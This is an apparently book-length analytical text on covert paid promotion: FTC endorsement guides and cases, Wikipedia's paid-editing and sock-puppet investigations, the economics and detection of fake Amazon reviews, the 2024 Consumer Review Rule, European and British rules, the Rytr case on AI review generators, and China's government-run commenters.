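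The letter was ambiguous enough to produce conflicting headlines. Next TV's *FTC* reported that the staff did not consider undisclosed payment deceptive in itself, but set a higher standard for marketing that targeted or recruited children. Mary Engle, the official responsible for advertising practices, was firmer in *FTC Moves to Unmask Word-of-Mouth Marketing*, saying "if you're being paid, you should disclose that," and adding that the agency had not brought any cases against word-of-mouth marketers. The marketers' trade association treated the letter as approval of self-regulation. Commercial Alert was pleased that the staff thought the practice could deceive, but called the refusal to investigate a "giant Christmas present" to the industry, according to ClickZ's *FTC Response to WOM Issue Won’t Change Much*.

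The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009), which took effect that December, revised the 1980 Endorsement Guides and gave clearer advice, applying the material-connection test to bloggers. The first step is to determine whether the speaker is acting independently or on behalf of an advertiser, which would make the post a "sponsored" message. A speaker who is paid, directly or through a third party, is acting for the advertiser. Otherwise the answer depends on factors such as the value of any free goods, the terms of any agreement, and whether the blogger has received products before or can expect more.

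The FTC illustrated the distinction with a woman who praises a new dog food on her blog. Her post is not an endorsement if she bought the food, or if a supermarket computer that tracks her purchases gave her a coupon for a free bag. But it is an endorsement if she received the bag through a marketing programme that regularly sends her products to review, even though she was free to write nothing. The FTC reasoned that such programmes exist to generate favourable talk. According to Perkins Coie's *New FTC Guidelines for Endorsements and Testimonials* (2009), a video-game blogger who receives a free console from its maker should likewise disclose the gift when reviewing it.

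Advertisers and marketers objected that they did not control what bloggers wrote, and that the rules might discourage new kinds of media that nobody yet understood. Some wanted the FTC to leave the problem to the industry. The FTC replied that the objectors had offered no evidence of such harm, and that social media would lose their value to consumers if people could not trust them. It also thought self-regulation worked best when backed by law enforcement. Under the guides, both the advertiser and the blogger could be liable for a misleading endorsement, and the FTC expected advertisers to train and monitor the bloggers they paid. The FTC said soon afterwards that any enforcement would concentrate on advertisers.

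Its first case of this kind concerned conduct from before the revision, which the general ban on deceptive practices already covered. Between November 2008 and May 2009, Reverb Communications, a public relations agency, posted reviews of its clients' games on Apple's iTunes store under names that suggested ordinary customers. The agency often received a share of the sales, according to the complaint described by the FTC (2010). Reverb and its owner, Tracie Snitker, agreed to remove the reviews and disclose such ties in future. They paid no fine, as Wolters Kluwer's *FTC Settles Case About Fake iTunes Reviews* (2010) noted, but each breach of the final order could cost up to $16,000. They admitted no violation, and Snitker told Hazley, a trade journalist, that she and the FTC would never have agreed on the facts.

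Legacy Learning Systems, a Nashville company, sold guitar lessons on DVD through affiliates. These were website owners who earned a commission when a reader followed their link and bought the lessons. Some wrote articles and blog posts that looked like independent reviews. Their commissions were between 20% and 45% of the price, according to *FTC says buyers strung along by deceptive endorsements for guitar DVDs* (2011), and the FTC attributed more than $5 million in sales to their endorsements. In March 2011 Legacy and its owner agreed to pay $250,000, check their 50 highest-earning affiliates and a random 50 others, and send the FTC monthly reports on whether those affiliates were disclosing their commissions.

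Blog Law Online's *Fine Day for FTC's Blogger Rules* (2011) called this the first monetary penalty under the guides, although it was technically a settlement of a deceptive advertising charge. The payment was at most 5% of the sales in question, so if Legacy's profit margin was higher than that, it would have made money even if it had been certain of getting caught. Some of those customers would presumably have bought the lessons from an affiliate who disclosed the commission, so Legacy gained less from hiding the commission than its total profit, but nobody knows how much less. The monitoring duty may have mattered more, because it made Legacy watch people whom the FTC would have struggled to find one by one.

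### Inside a Wikipedia investigation

Wikipedia's volunteer editors cannot fine anyone, but they have two advantages over a regulator: a public record of almost every change to every article, and administrators, experienced volunteers with extra powers, who can block an account within minutes. An editor may have more than one account, such as a second one for use on public computers, as long as the accounts do not pose as different people in a discussion or help their owner evade a block.

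A sock-puppet investigation on the English-language Wikipedia usually runs as follows.

1. An editor who suspects that several accounts belong to one person opens a public case, normally named after the oldest account. The report must include links to particular edits that suggest a connection, such as the same odd phrase, the same obscure articles, or one account arriving to support another in a vote on deleting a page.
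2. A volunteer clerk or an administrator reviews the report. If the behaviour already makes the link obvious, the case can go straight to a decision.
3. If it does not, they can ask for help from a CheckUser, one of a few dozen trusted volunteers who can see the IP addresses and browser details behind recent edits. Wikipedia keeps these data for about 90 days, and its rules forbid searching them without a good reason.
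4. The CheckUser reports how strong the technical match is, on a scale that runs from "confirmed" to "unrelated", and normally keeps the addresses themselves private.
5. An administrator weighs the technical and behavioural evidence. If it is convincing, the administrator blocks the extra accounts indefinitely and may block the main account too. Editors can then delete pages that the person created while evading an earlier block, provided nobody else has contributed much to them.

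The last step calls for judgment, because neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Everyone in a university library may share an IP address, while one person using a commercial privacy service can appear to be in several countries. Two fans of the same band may make similar edits. Editors therefore treat recruited friends or employees much like sock puppets if they seem to be there only to push one person's side of an argument. Blocking users doesn't require establishing their real names or proving that anyone paid them, and they can appeal.

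### Wiki-PR, the disclosure rule and Orangemoody

One such investigation began in 2012 with a few suspicious accounts and grew to cover hundreds. Editors traced many of them to Wiki-PR, a Texas company that wrote and maintained Wikipedia articles for paying clients. By October 2013 they had blocked more than 250 accounts, and the volunteer community banned the company and anyone working for it from editing. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in November.

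At that time, the English Wikipedia discouraged people from writing about their own clients, but the site's terms of use did not expressly require paid editors to name their clients. In June 2014 the Foundation began requiring anyone who receives or expects compensation for a contribution to disclose the employer, the client and any other relevant affiliation. Editors can do this on their user page, on the article's discussion page or in the short note that accompanies an edit. The terms let individual Wikimedia projects adopt a different rule, and Wikimedia Commons, which hosts images, chose not to require disclosure. A professor may still edit articles in her field without a disclosure, unless her university is paying her specifically to do so.

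This is sponsor disclosure, but it mainly serves other editors. Readers seldom look at discussion pages, so someone who reads an article about a company may not learn that the company paid for part of it. Volunteers can use the notice to see which edits to check for flattery and missing criticism. The English Wikipedia also asks paid editors to propose changes on the discussion page and let an unpaid volunteer decide whether to make them.

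A network called Orangemoody, after the first account that investigators identified, ignored the rule. Its operators looked for businesses and artists whose articles Wikipedia editors had rejected as drafts or deleted. Posing as experienced editors, they offered to get an article published for a fee. One account then created the page, often reusing the rejected text, and another approved it. The operators later demanded a monthly payment from some customers to protect the page from deletion. Volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles in late August 2015, after weeks of work by CheckUsers.

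Many of Orangemoody's customers were victims as well as sponsors. They had paid for hidden promotion, but some apparently believed they were dealing with Wikipedia staff or established volunteers. Deleting the articles removed the promotion and stopped the operators from charging to protect those articles. The operators remained anonymous and could register new accounts.

### How the rule has held, and AI-written text

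The disclosure rule has worked better as a basis for removing edits than as a deterrent. It gave agencies that wanted to behave openly a clear procedure, and in 2014 several large public relations firms publicly promised to follow Wikipedia's policies. But covert editing continued. In 2019 an advertising agency working for The North Face, an outdoor clothing company, replaced photographs in Wikipedia articles about scenic places with pictures that included the company's products, hoping the pictures would rank high in Google's image results. Editors undid the changes after the agency boasted about the campaign in a video, and The North Face apologised. Nobody can tell whether undisclosed paid editing has become rarer, because the edits that editors miss cannot be counted.

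Wikipedia has added other obstacles since then. Since 2018, new users of the English edition have needed an account at least four days old with ten edits before they can publish an article directly, although they can still submit a draft for review. A patient operator can easily meet those requirements. The Foundation's terms, as revised in 2023, also allow it to require mediation with undisclosed paid editors, but that helps only if it can identify them.

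Wikipedia's editors first saw text written by language models mainly as a quality problem. The models produced fluent articles with invented references, and volunteers had to spend far longer checking a page than its author had spent generating it. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete such pages without the usual week of discussion if the pages showed clear signs that no person had reviewed them, such as citations to nonexistent works or leftover remarks addressed to the chatbot's user. Since March 2026 it has barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite article content, except to lightly copy-edit their own text or to translate, and a person must check the result in both cases.

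The ban does not address hidden payment, so a public relations writer who writes every word by hand breaks only the disclosure rule. Editors enforce the ban partly by spotting slips, such as a chatbot's reply left in an article. Similar slips exposed Lott and Figes. A paid editor who removes those traces and checks the references is much harder to catch. Under Wikipedia's guidance, editors should not punish anyone based on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model.

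## Fake product reviews, 2009–2026

Shoppers judging a product review have much less to go on than Wikipedia's editors, who can look up every change an account has made. Shoppers see a name, a star rating, a few sentences and perhaps a badge saying that the reviewer bought the product, and sellers can buy all of these. By 2020, many sellers were recruiting reviewers through Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review".

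### How a seller buys a review

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, describe how research assistants monitored these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. On an average day in 2020 the researchers found 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews, although some people belonged to several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they soon reappeared. A purchase usually went like this:

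1. The seller posts a picture of the product and asks for reviews.
2. An interested member receives search words instead of a link, so that the visit to Amazon looks like ordinary shopping.
3. The member buys the product at full price, which earns the review a "verified purchase" badge.
4. About ten days later the member posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs.
5. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller also pays a commission, which averages $6.24.

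In the Facebook trade, the reviewer gets the refund only for a five-star review, and shoppers never learn about the refund. Many of these reviewers never opened the box. Amazon's own Vine programme also gives reviewers free products, but it labels their reviews and lets them criticise the products.

Sellers often leave the recruiting to brokers. Oak and Shafiq (2021), in *The Fault in the Stars*, posed as buyers to get brokers' product lists, then surveyed 38 brokers' agents and 36 reviewers. The agents lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and earned an average of $4.42 per review. They worked in teams of up to 200, with training slides, leader boards and monthly bonuses. Seven had no other full-time job. The reviewers lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and all had university degrees. Most wanted free household goods, though one claimed to have made more than $300 in a month by reselling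 them. Agents coached reviewers to browse similar products for at least a minute before buying, and some reviewers wrote occasional negative reviews to look like ordinary customers.

Besides Facebook, the marketplaces for fake reviews include specialised websites that coordinate people or bots to post them, as Osborne (2026) describes in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. Companies can also manipulate reviews without recruiting anyone. Their employees can pose as customers, as in several of the cases below, and a company that controls its own review page can hold back the bad reviews. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* lists two more ways around Amazon's badge. A seller can send unordered parcels to random addresses registered with Amazon accounts, so that each counts as a purchase, or attach its product to a listing that already has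 good reviews.

### When a fake review pays for itself

A seller who buys a review gets most of the money back, because the reviewer first pays Amazon for the product and Amazon passes the price on, minus its commission. He and colleagues use this to work out how many extra sales a fake review must bring in. Let *P* be the price and *m* the profit margin before fees, as a share of the price. Let *t* be sales tax, *f* PayPal's fee and *c* Amazon's commission, also as shares of the price. If the seller pays the reviewer nothing beyond the refund, one fake review costs

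*P*(1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*),

and each extra genuine sale earns *P*(*m* − *c*). The seller breaks even when the number of extra sales is

(1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*).

If a $25 product costs $15 to make, *m* is 0.4. With sales tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8%, the seller loses $4.37 to tax and fees and gives away a product that cost $15, so the review costs $19.37. Each extra sale earns $8, so the seller needs about 2.4 extra sales to recover that cost. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. The cost of a review is therefore easier to recover on cheaply made goods with large markups, which are often the ones shoppers most need warning about.

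This calculation leaves out any punishment, but it shows why the speed of removal matters. The first seller loses money on a review if Amazon deletes it before it has brought in a third sale.

Amazon was slow to delete reviews. It eventually removed about 43% of the reviews of products in the sample, against 23% for comparable products, so it evidently had some ability to identify which products to check. But deleted reviews had been up for a median of 53 days and an average of more than 100, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Products also kept their improved places in Amazon's search results for months after the recruiting ended. Oak and Shafiq followed about 1,600 other products for six weeks and found that nearly half lost no reviews. Amazon removed only 20 of the products, and many sellers replaced deleted reviews by buying more.

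### Did the reviews help good products or bad ones?

Some economists have argued that bought reviews may be fairly harmless. A new product has no reputation, so the seller of a good one might pay for its first few reviews, much as it would pay for advertising, and then earn honest praise from the customers those reviews attract. On this theory, sellers of bad products would gain less, because their customers would soon complain.

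The Amazon data mostly contradict this. Only 94 of the 1,500 products sought fake reviews in their first month on sale. After recruiting began, the number of reviews per week roughly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, but the rating fell back within two to four weeks. Once recruiting stopped, sales declined and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. The rise was sharpest for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, which are the ones the benign theory should fit best. One-star reviews are an imperfect measure of quality, because some may come from buyers who received an ordinary product after inflated ratings led them to expect a better one, but those buyers were also misled.

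Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20 when recruiting began. The increase includes purchases by the paid reviewers, and sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues studied a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the purge missed most of the boost from those reviews but were otherwise similar, so they served as a control group. The comparison showed that the fake reviews themselves caused a significant rise in sales.

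### Hotels, restaurants and attacks on rivals

Earlier researchers could not observe sellers buying fake reviews, so they looked for signs of them in the reviews themselves. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Only people who had booked through Expedia could review a hotel there, whereas anyone could post on TripAdvisor. A noisy hotel should attract complaints on both sites, so comparing the two removes much of the effect of the hotel's real quality.

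Because the two sites might still have attracted different kinds of traveller, the researchers asked whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating. They expected these to be independent hotels whose owners had only one property, because a chain risks its whole brand if one hotel is caught. Such independents did have a greater share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than other hotels, and the hotels next door to them had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor. A liking for small hotels among TripAdvisor's users would not explain the neighbours' bad reviews. PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* describes an early version of the study, which covered half a million reviews of 3,082 hotels. The method can reveal a pattern across many hotels but cannot show that any particular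 review is fake.

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied review fraud using reviews that Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, had filtered as suspicious. Yelp's software hides these reviews from its main pages but leaves them available to anyone who looks. Yelp had filtered about 16% of the more than 316,000 Boston restaurant reviews in the study. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to have them. Suspicious negative reviews increased when a restaurant faced more competition from independents serving similar food. Yelp's filter makes mistakes and may flag an honest newcomer's first review, so as a check the study also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting.

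Attacks on rivals appear in both of these studies but not in the Amazon groups. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, a 2024 follow-up, reports that sellers there bought only positive reviews throughout the observation period. Cost is a likely reason, because a seller who plants a verified complaint about a competitor must pay full price for the competitor's product, and the competitor keeps the money. A seller who buys praise for its own product gets most of the price back, so requiring proof of purchase may protect rivals better than shoppers. Sellers may also arrange attacks in places the researchers did not look.

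### Why readers and software miss them

People are poor at spotting a fake review from its text. In 2011 Ott and colleagues paid online workers $1 per review to write 400 glowing reviews of Chicago hotels as if they had stayed there, and matched these with 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. Three students then judged 160 of the reviews. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They tended to judge reviews genuine. Software trained on the words and phrases in the reviews was right nearly 90% of the time.

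That success may not carry over to a real website. The fake and genuine reviews came from different sources, so the software could have learned to distinguish hired workers from TripAdvisor users instead of fake reviews from genuine ones. To separate these effects, *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) controls where reviews came from and whether the writers owned the products. It also notes that some of the supposedly genuine Amazon reviews in such studies may be fake.

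Oak and Shafiq tested software on a set of products, half of which they knew were seeking bought reviews and half of which Amazon sold directly. The best program was correct 82% of the time. On a site where only 5% of products had bought reviews, however, the same error rates would mean that about four in five of the products it flagged had none. Amazon has better data, including customers' browsing histories and IP addresses, but it also loses money whenever it bans a real customer by mistake.

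Language models make the text even less useful as evidence. In a 2025 study by Meng and colleagues, people asked to tell genuine product reviews from model-written ones were right 50.8% of the time. Estimates of the share of published reviews written by language models vary with the website and the detector. One estimate with a clear sample comes from Pangram Labs, which sells detection software. In 2025 it checked nearly 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products and classified about 3% as AI-written. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others, and 93% had the verified-purchase badge.

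That 3% includes honest customers who asked a chatbot to tidy up their writing and leaves out bought reviews written by people, so it is not an estimate of fake reviews. The badges suggest that an AI-written fake on Amazon still usually needs an account and a purchase. A model saves the reviewer ten minutes of writing, but the main expense in the $25 example was the product, so free text would barely change the seller's costs. On a site that lets anyone post, writing is a much larger share of the cost, so a model saves proportionally more.

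### Enforcement before the 2024 rule

New York brought the first notable state cases. In July 2009 Lifestyle Lift, a cosmetic surgery company, agreed to pay the state $300,000 because its employees had posed as satisfied patients online. The attorney general's office had found an internal e-mail telling staff to spend a slow Friday posting "as a satisfied client".

In Operation Clean Turf, the same office spent a year investigating businesses that supplied such reviews. Its investigators posed as the owners of a Brooklyn yoghurt shop and phoned search engine optimisation companies to ask for help with bad reviews. Several offered to write fake reviews. These companies hired freelancers in the Philippines, Bangladesh and eastern Europe for $1 to $10 per review and disguised their IP addresses. In September 2013, 19 companies agreed to stop and to pay more than $350,000 in total, with individual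 penalties from $2,500 to just under $100,000. Because the investigators posed as customers, they did not have to trace suspicious reviews back to their authors, which had been the hard part of pursuing sock puppets.

The amount companies paid in FTC cases depended heavily on the kind of offence and the legal tools available. Sunday Riley Modern Skincare had its staff post fake reviews on the website of Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, between 2015 and 2017. When Sephora removed some, the staff began hiding their IP addresses. The founder, Sunday Riley, also e-mailed employees telling them to mark critical reviews as unhelpful until they disappeared, adding that "this directly translates to sales". The company settled in October 2019 by promising not to do it again, without paying anything or admitting wrongdoing. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought such terms would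 not deter anyone.

On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with Devumi, which had sold fake followers, subscribers and views to clients who included actors, athletes and musicians. Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. The settlement imposed a $2.5 million judgment on Devumi's owner but suspended most of it once he had paid $250,000.

From 2015 to 2019, the online clothing retailer Fashion Nova automatically published four- and five-star reviews on its website and held back lower ones for approval. It never approved hundreds of thousands of them. The published reviews could all have been sincere, but the selection made them misleading. In January 2022, the company agreed to pay $4.2 million in the FTC's first case over hidden negative reviews.

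By then the agency had lost its usual way of getting refunds. For decades it had asked federal courts to order repayment under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender ordered to repay $1.27 billion, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b) does not authorise repayment orders. The FTC could still sue for refunds after winning an administrative case, but it would have to prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies could still agree to pay in a settlement, as Fashion Nova did, but they had more reason to refuse.

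A formal rule offered a way round this. If a company breaks an FTC trade rule, the agency can go directly to federal court for refunds, and it can seek civil penalties if the company knew, or can fairly be presumed to have known, that it was breaking the rule. A rule can therefore make a first offence expensive, which the 2009 Endorsement Guides never did. In terms of the deterrence condition, a rule increases the penalty but not the chance of detection.

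### The Consumer Review Rule

The FTC adopted the Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials unanimously in August 2024, and it took effect that October. It covers six kinds of conduct:

- **Fake reviews.** A business may not write, sell or buy reviews or testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether that person used the product, or what the experience was like.
- **Payment for a particular opinion.** A business may not offer money or gifts on condition that a review is positive, or that it is negative.
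- **Insider reviews.** Officers and managers may not review their own company's products without disclosing the tie, and the rule restricts how they solicit reviews from employees and relatives.
- **Company-controlled review sites.** A company may not run a site that claims to offer independent reviews of products that include its own.
- **Suppression.** A business may not use baseless legal threats or intimidation to get rid of bad reviews, or hide them while implying that its page shows most or all of those it has received.
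- **Fake influence.** Nobody may sell or buy fake followers or views for commercial purposes if they know, or should know, that these are fake.

The first item includes AI-written reviews by people who do not exist, an example the FTC gave when it announced the rule. It applies equally to a review that an employee typed by hand, and a real customer who uses a chatbot to describe a real experience does not break it. Businesses can still ask all their customers for reviews, and can reward them if the reward does not depend on what they write, though the Endorsement Guides may require disclosure. Websites that only host other people's reviews are largely exempt. The FTC also proposed banning the practice of moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one, but left that out of the final rule. It can still challenge the practice as deceptive under its general powers.

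The first public enforcement came more than a year later, on 22 December 2025, when the FTC announced that its staff had sent warning letters to ten companies, based on consumers' complaints and information from the companies themselves. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) notes that the agency had not determined that any of them had broken the rule. The companies had five days to respond and faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if the FTC sued and won.

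The first cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC charged TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. According to the agency, until at least November 2024 the company's website carried several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. Truth in Advertising, a campaign group, reproduces one in which a parent is delighted that her 13-year-old daughter has grown an inch. TruHeight also offered free or discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews. The FTC also alleged that the company used fake, bot-run social media profiles to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Truth in Advertising attributes the fabricated reviews to employees or "AI chatbots", a term the FTC's announcement does not use.

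TruHeight and its two owners settled. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended the rest once they had paid $750,000, because the FTC said they could not afford the full amount. At $53,088 per violation, a thousand fake reviews could in theory cost a company $53 million. But a company's assets limit what it actually pays, and a small seller can spend its profits before anyone sues.

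In May the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, joined Illinois in suing Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that took calls for home repairs. The company had allegedly invented local plumbers, electricians and garage-door repairers across the country. Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme* puts the number of fictitious business profiles on Google at more than 15,000. Callers often reached representatives in the Philippines, who promised technicians without knowing whether any were available. When real customers left one-star reviews, the company allegedly added five-star ones to dilute them. Forty invented five-star reviews would raise the average rating of a business with ten one-star reviews from 1.0 to 4.2.

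*FTC says 'sextortion' protection companies deceived customers about services* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October case against Dmitry Belkin and 12 of his companies, which sold help to people whom blackmailers were threatening with nude photographs. The FTC alleges that the companies took at least $60 million and failed to deliver most of the protection they advertised. They allegedly filled their websites with fake praise and hired Uber drivers to pose for testimonials. Unhappy customers complained to a fake version of the Better Business Bureau's website, which Belkin controlled, and some received partial refunds in return for taking down bad reviews. Johnson reports charges under the FTC Act's general ban and a telemarketing law, so the agency does not need the new rule for every case involving reviews. A court temporarily halted the business at the FTC's request (FTC, 2026).

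In November, Shein, a fast-fashion retailer, agreed to the largest payment, $100 million. The FTC accused it of suppressing negative reviews, but also of misleading customers about delivery times and the origin of its cotton, so it is unclear how much of the sum relates to reviews. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the money will go to affected consumers and that Shein did not admit liability. Hooke (2026), in *Shopped at Shein?*, reports that the settlement was still a proposal in early December.

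These cases show that the FTC will use its powers against companies that fake reviews on a large scale. It is not yet clear whether other sellers have stopped, because most of the cases are less than a year old and nobody has repeated the Amazon study since the rule took effect.

### What Europe and Britain ask of websites

European law puts more responsibility on the sites that display reviews. Since May 2022, European Union rules have banned businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. A trader also may not claim that its reviews come from real customers unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Any trader that gives access to reviews must tell shoppers whether and how it checks them. Shortly before these rules applied, the European Commission and national authorities examined 223 large websites and could not confirm that 144 of them were doing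 enough to ensure reviews were authentic.

Britain went further in April 2025, when it banned fake reviews, reviews that conceal an incentive, and services that help people post either. Websites that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer and competition regulator, can decide that a company has broken the law and fine it without going to court first.

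| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or writing fake reviews | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Duty on sites that host reviews | Largely exempt from the 2024 rule | Explain whether and how they check reviews | Take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, in coordinated cross-border cases | 10% of worldwide turnover |

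The CMA had already pressed platforms to act under older law. After it intervened, Facebook removed 16,000 groups that traded in fake reviews by April 2021. In June 2021 the CMA opened investigations into Google and Amazon, and both eventually gave formal undertakings. Google promised in January 2025 to improve its detection, to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had used fake reviews, and to disable new reviews for businesses that did so repeatedly. It also agreed to delete the reviews of people who repeatedly posted fakes and to ban them from posting more. Amazon made similar promises in June 2025, including sanctions for sellers and action against those who attach their products to other products' reviews.

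A warning on a business's profile tells shoppers that the owner cheated, which leaves the owner worse off than if they had never bought reviews. If Google only removed the fakes, later visitors would not learn about the cheating, and the owner would risk losing only some reviews. Warnings work best on businesses that cannot easily start again under another name, such as restaurants with regular customers.

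### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

Under the review rule, a seller who posts AI-written praise from invented customers is breaking the law. It is less clear when the company that provides the writing tool is responsible. The FTC tried to settle this in September 2024 with a case against Rytr, whose subscription service used a language model to write many kinds of text, including reviews.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* places the Rytr case in Operation AI Comply, a group of FTC actions over AI. The FTC alleged that a subscriber could enter a few words and receive a detailed review containing specific claims unrelated to the input. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a doctrine covering businesses that supply the materials for someone else's deception.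 It also called the service unfair, arguing that it was likely to pollute the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the order against Rytr. A year later Ferguson was chairman, and the White House had told the FTC to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". With Rytr's consent, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner by then, set the order aside on 22 December 2025, the same day the FTC announced its ten warning letters.

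Their reasons appear in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. They identified three situations in which a supplier had been liable under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, and found that Rytr fitted none of them:

- The supplier itself writes deceptive marketing material for sellers to use. Rytr supplied a tool, and the FTC had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing material itself.
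- The product is inherently deceptive. The FTC's own complaint had acknowledged that Rytr could produce a first draft for a customer to edit.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use the product to deceive. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

They rejected the unfairness charge for a similar reason. The complaint had not shown that the service had injured consumers or was likely to. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the theory would also condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers" or other tools people can use to write a false advertisement.

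The pencil comparison goes too far because Rytr, unlike a pencil, could make up details about a product the user had never seen. An honest customer also doesn't need a thousand reviews, so those records might have been enough to make Rytr ask what some subscribers were doing. But the FTC had not traced the text to reviews that sellers had posted, which would have made its case stronger. Without that link, it was asking to ban a feature because people might misuse it, even though the customer with the broken dishwasher and poor English could have used it honestly.

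Even after the reversal, a toolmaker could still face a case if it ignored clear evidence that a customer was running a fake-review business, because the commissioners accepted that a supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know about a buyer's deception. Liability is easier to establish when the supplier publishes the misleading material itself. In November 2024 the FTC used the same doctrine against Sitejabber, a review platform with AI features. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* reports that the company allegedly inflated its clients' average ratings and review counts. Many of those ratings came from shoppers who had not yet received their orders.

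Even if the original order had stood, it would have bound only Rytr. Any general-purpose chatbot can write a product review, so a seller who lost access to one tool could switch to another within minutes. Finding reviewers with established accounts, getting them to buy the product and refunding them through PayPal takes more work and leaves more records for an investigator to follow.

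## Government-run comment campaigns, 2004–2025

Government agencies or contractors in China, Russia, South Korea and the United States have posted as ordinary citizens, but they organised the work differently and wrote very different things. Unlike a seller who buys fake reviews, a government doesn't have to earn the money back in sales. It can assign commenting to people it already pays, and it sometimes controls the police who would investigate.

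### China: cheering from government offices

China's hidden commenters are known as the "50-cent party", after a rumour that each post earned its author half a yuan, about eight US cents. Propaganda officials in the city of Changsha were reportedly hiring commentators by 2004. For years outsiders could only guess which posts the hidden commenters had written, and most journalists and scholars assumed they argued with the government's critics.

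In December 2014 an anonymous blogger leaked two years of e-mails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identified 43,757 posts in the e-mails, many of which workers had sent in to show that they had completed their assignments. More than 200 government bodies, including the tax bureau and the district court, contributed 99.3% of the posts. The paper found no evidence that anyone earned 50 cents, or anything extra, for a post, and no sign of bots.

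In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. About 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and thanks to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% praised officials or policies without answering anyone. In a separate sample of posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party, 65% were arguments or taunts, so Chinese readers seem to have suspected the wrong people.

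Zhanggong might have been unusual, so King and colleagues looked for similar accounts elsewhere, selecting them without regard to what they posted. They chose users of Weibo, a Chinese site resembling Twitter, who had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, the mixture of posts from these accounts was similar, with 64% cheerleading and about 8% arguments or taunts.

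To check that they had found the right people, the researchers posed as ordinary users and messaged account holders to ask whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected commenters said yes, as did 57% of those known from the leak, compared with 19% of a comparison group of other users. The similar rates in the first two groups suggest that they had, although only 6.5% of the people contacted replied.

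The study's best-known number, 448 million posts a year, comes from scaling up the leak:

1. The leak contained 30,215 posts from one 365-day period. The researchers had found 1,031 accounts of the suspicious type in Zhanggong, of which 202 appeared in the leak. They therefore multiplied the posts by 1,031 ÷ 202, which gave about 154,000 for the district.
2. Dividing by the district's estimated 290,000 internet users gave 0.531 posts per user.
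3. Applying that rate to Jiangxi, with national figures for urban and rural internet use, gave 10.65 million posts for the province.
4. Dividing by Jiangxi's 14.68 million internet users gave a new rate of 0.7255. Multiplying this by China's 617.58 million users gave 448 million.

The figure of 448 million is a rough estimate given without a margin of error, and it assumes that the rest of China behaved like one district. It also depends on the change of rate in the last step, since applying the original 0.531 to the whole country would give about 328 million. About 212 million of the 448 million posts would have appeared on commercial sites, or about one in 380 posts there. The study's figure of one in 178 seems to count posts on government sites as well.

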